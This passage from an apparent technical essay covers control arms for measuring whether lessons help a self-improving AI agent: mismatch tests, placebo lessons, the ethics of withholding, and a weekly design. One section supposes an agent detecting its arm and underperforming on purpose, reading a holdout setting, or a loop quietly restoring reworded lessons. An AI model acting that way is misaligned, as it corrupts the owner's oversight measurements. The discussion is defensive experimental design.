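The easiest way to detect a problem with the control arm is to compare the number of control runs with the number the owner intended. People who run online services call a significant difference a sample ratio mismatch. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists wrong assignments and lost data among the possible causes. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes how eBay checks for mismatches automatically.

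The usual test adds up the squared differences in both arms:

χ² = (control runs − expected control runs)²/expected control runs + (treated runs − expected treated runs)²/expected treated runs

If assignment works, χ² exceeds 10.8 in about 1 of 1,000 checks. With 1,000 runs and a 10% control rate, χ² exceeds 10.8 when there are 68 or fewer control runs, or 132 or more.

Earlier, users who cancelled 20 failing control runs made a useful lesson look harmful. The log for that week would show 80 control runs out of 980, where the owner expected 98. This gives

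χ² = (80 − 98)²/98 + (900 − 882)²/882 = 3.3 + 0.4 = 3.7

One week isn't enough to set off the alarm, but after three such weeks the totals are 240 out of 2,940, χ² is 11.0, and the alarm goes off. The owner should test the running totals as well as each week's counts, with a stricter threshold or an anytime-valid test to allow for the repeated checks.

The expected numbers must come from the owner's copy of the rate. If the agent lowers the rate to 5% and the log correctly records that each run now has a 95% chance of getting the lesson, a test based on the log would not detect the change.

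As a second check, the owner can add a dummy lesson with no text and let the program assign it like any other. Runs with and without it receive the same prompt, so the two groups should do equally well. With 500 runs a week in each group, about one week in 20 will show a significant difference by chance, usually of six points or a little more. Significant differences in several weeks out of ten would point to a fault in the assignment, the scoring or the log. This check can't detect a fault that affects only real lessons.

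The owner also needs to know whether the lesson was really missing from the control runs. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* separates several stages at which a skill can act, from appearing in a list to being loaded and followed. The harness can search the final prompt of every run for the lesson's text and its description, and count what it finds in each arm. If the errors occur at random, then

measured effect = true effect × (share of treated runs with the lesson − share of control runs with it)

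If the lesson gets into 20% of the control runs, a 4-point effect will appear as 3.2 points. If the agent has copied the lesson into its main prompt, all runs in both arms contain it and the measured effect is zero.

Comparing the number of runs for each option with the amount of evidence stored for it can reveal faults in how a system stores results early on. Bob's harness had chosen one model 261 times but retained almost no evidence about it, because every update for any option also shrank the evidence for all the others (*The bandit that forgot every reward*). Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* recommends looking at a holdout regularly, for example once a month, and not only when it ends.

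If an algorithm adjusts the rate, the owner can test whether it has learned anything real. After the Oralytics trial, Trella and colleagues reran their algorithm 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in a given situation. In the real trial, the algorithm had increasingly favored evening prompts for people who had brushed poorly, had recently received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. This trend went well beyond what the simulations produced. A similar preference for morning prompts, among people who had received more prompts, was probably due to chance.

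### Is it right to withhold something useful?

Bob's objection that withholding lessons makes some sessions worse is weak until someone has tested the lessons. If a lesson is as likely to harm as to help, control runs do no worse on average than treated ones. According to Statsig, Facebook withholds ads from some users long-term, and few people would say those users are worse off than the ones who see ads.

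The objection is much stronger once the owner has good evidence that a lesson helps. If the lesson adds ten points, a permanent 10% control arm loses about 520 successes a year. Testing the lesson for one week in every quarter with an even split would lose about 200. But if a model update made the lesson equally harmful just after one of these tests, the agent could lose 1,200 successes over the 12 weeks before the next one. With a 10% control arm, the owner would probably have detected the change after about two weeks and 200 lost successes. The better choice depends on how often the model and the work change.

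Averages are a poor guide for changes that prevent rare disasters. Suppose one run in 1,000 ends in a serious loss without a lesson that tells the agent to ask before deleting a customer's files, and none do with it. Two losses in the control arm and none elsewhere would be fairly convincing evidence that the lesson works, because if it did nothing, the chance of both falling in a 10% control arm would be one in 100. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least two, the owner would need 3,000 control runs over 30 weeks, which would cause three serious losses on average. The owner should not run that experiment on real customers' files, but can test the lesson on copies.

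HeartSteps excludes dangerous moments from randomisation. If the phone's sensors suggest that someone is driving, the app sends nothing. An agent's owner can likewise list lessons that every live run must include and tasks to exclude from experiments. The program must apply both lists before it randomises, and the estimates then cover only the remaining lessons and tasks.

If the agent works for customers, the owner should tell them about the experiment and let them exclude jobs in advance. As in METR's study of developers, the estimate won't cover the excluded jobs, but the two arms will stay comparable.

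### Old versions and agents that notice

A frozen version eventually becomes a poor standard. If a supplier changes its data format and the owner repairs only the current version, the gap between the two versions will grow for a reason unrelated to learning. The owner should apply such repairs to both versions and record them. It also helps to replace the reference version every quarter, with some overlap between the old and new ones, like Spotify's successive holdback groups. Occasionally running the original version on practice tasks can then measure the total change since the beginning.

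A capable agent may also work out which arm it is in. It could then put in less effort during control runs, or look up the missing lesson. There seems to be no evidence yet of an agent doing this to spoil a control arm, but some systems make the arm easy to identify. In the gptme framework, a setting called GPTME_LESSONS_HOLDOUT disables chosen lessons in test runs, and an agent that can run shell commands may be able to read it. The owner should keep the arm's name out of prompts, file names and settings, and hide it from whoever judges the results. A placebo lesson makes the prompts in the two arms look more alike.

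None of this fully hides the difference, because the treated agent can see the lesson. The self-improvement loop can detect the difference even more easily, since it reads transcripts of many runs and could see that a lesson is sometimes missing. Keeping control transcripts away from the loop reduces this risk but deprives it of a tenth of its experience. If the loop restores the lesson anyway, the search of the final prompts should find it, unless the loop has reworded it.

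### A design for 1,000 runs a week

The owner in the running example could combine these methods at modest cost. At the start of each quarter, the owner saves the agent's prompts, lessons, code and memory store as a reference version. A separate program randomly assigns each task to an arm, sending 10% of the runs to the reference version, which uses the current model and a read-only copy of the saved store. Lessons on the safety list stay in both versions.

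This gives about 100 control runs a week. By the formula used earlier, the comparison can detect a ten-point effect in about two weeks and a five-point effect in about nine, so both fit within a 13-week quarter. A two-point effect would take about a year to detect, so the owner has to look for effects that small on practice tasks. The two versions are almost identical in the first few days, so a very large gap then would suggest a fault in the experiment.

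The reference arm measures the combined effect of all the quarter's changes. When the owner doubts a particular lesson, the program randomizes that lesson separately within the other 900 runs, withholding it from half of them for one week and then from 10% until the quarter ends. One week is enough to detect a ten-point effect if the lesson applies to every run. For a lesson that matches only a few runs, the owner can use forks or practice tasks instead.

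Every Monday the owner checks the number of control runs, the dummy lesson and the search for withheld text. An alarm suspends any decision based on the affected weeks, but the control runs continue.

Only the owner may change the 10% rate, though the agent can request a change and give reasons. Any change starts on a Monday, applies to whole weeks and is logged with its date. If the owner's performance is judged by the agent's success rate, a second person should approve any reduction, because the owner then has the same incentive as the loop to remove control runs.

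The owner closes a question about a lesson by deciding, after the planned test ends, whether to keep, change or delete the lesson. The log should include the result, its margin of error, and the model and tasks it applies to. Bob closed a question in a similar way in *The 3% Problem*. Bob decided against building a system to control which lessons appear in which sessions because a pilot had found an effect of only 3%, but planned to rerun the comparison every month.

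The owner retests a lesson when the agent gets a new model, when somebody rewrites the lesson or a closely related one, when the share of repairs in the work changes by more than ten percentage points, or when the current version falls significantly behind the reference version. If none of these happens within a year, the owner retests the lesson anyway, because an unnoticed change could have made the old result wrong.
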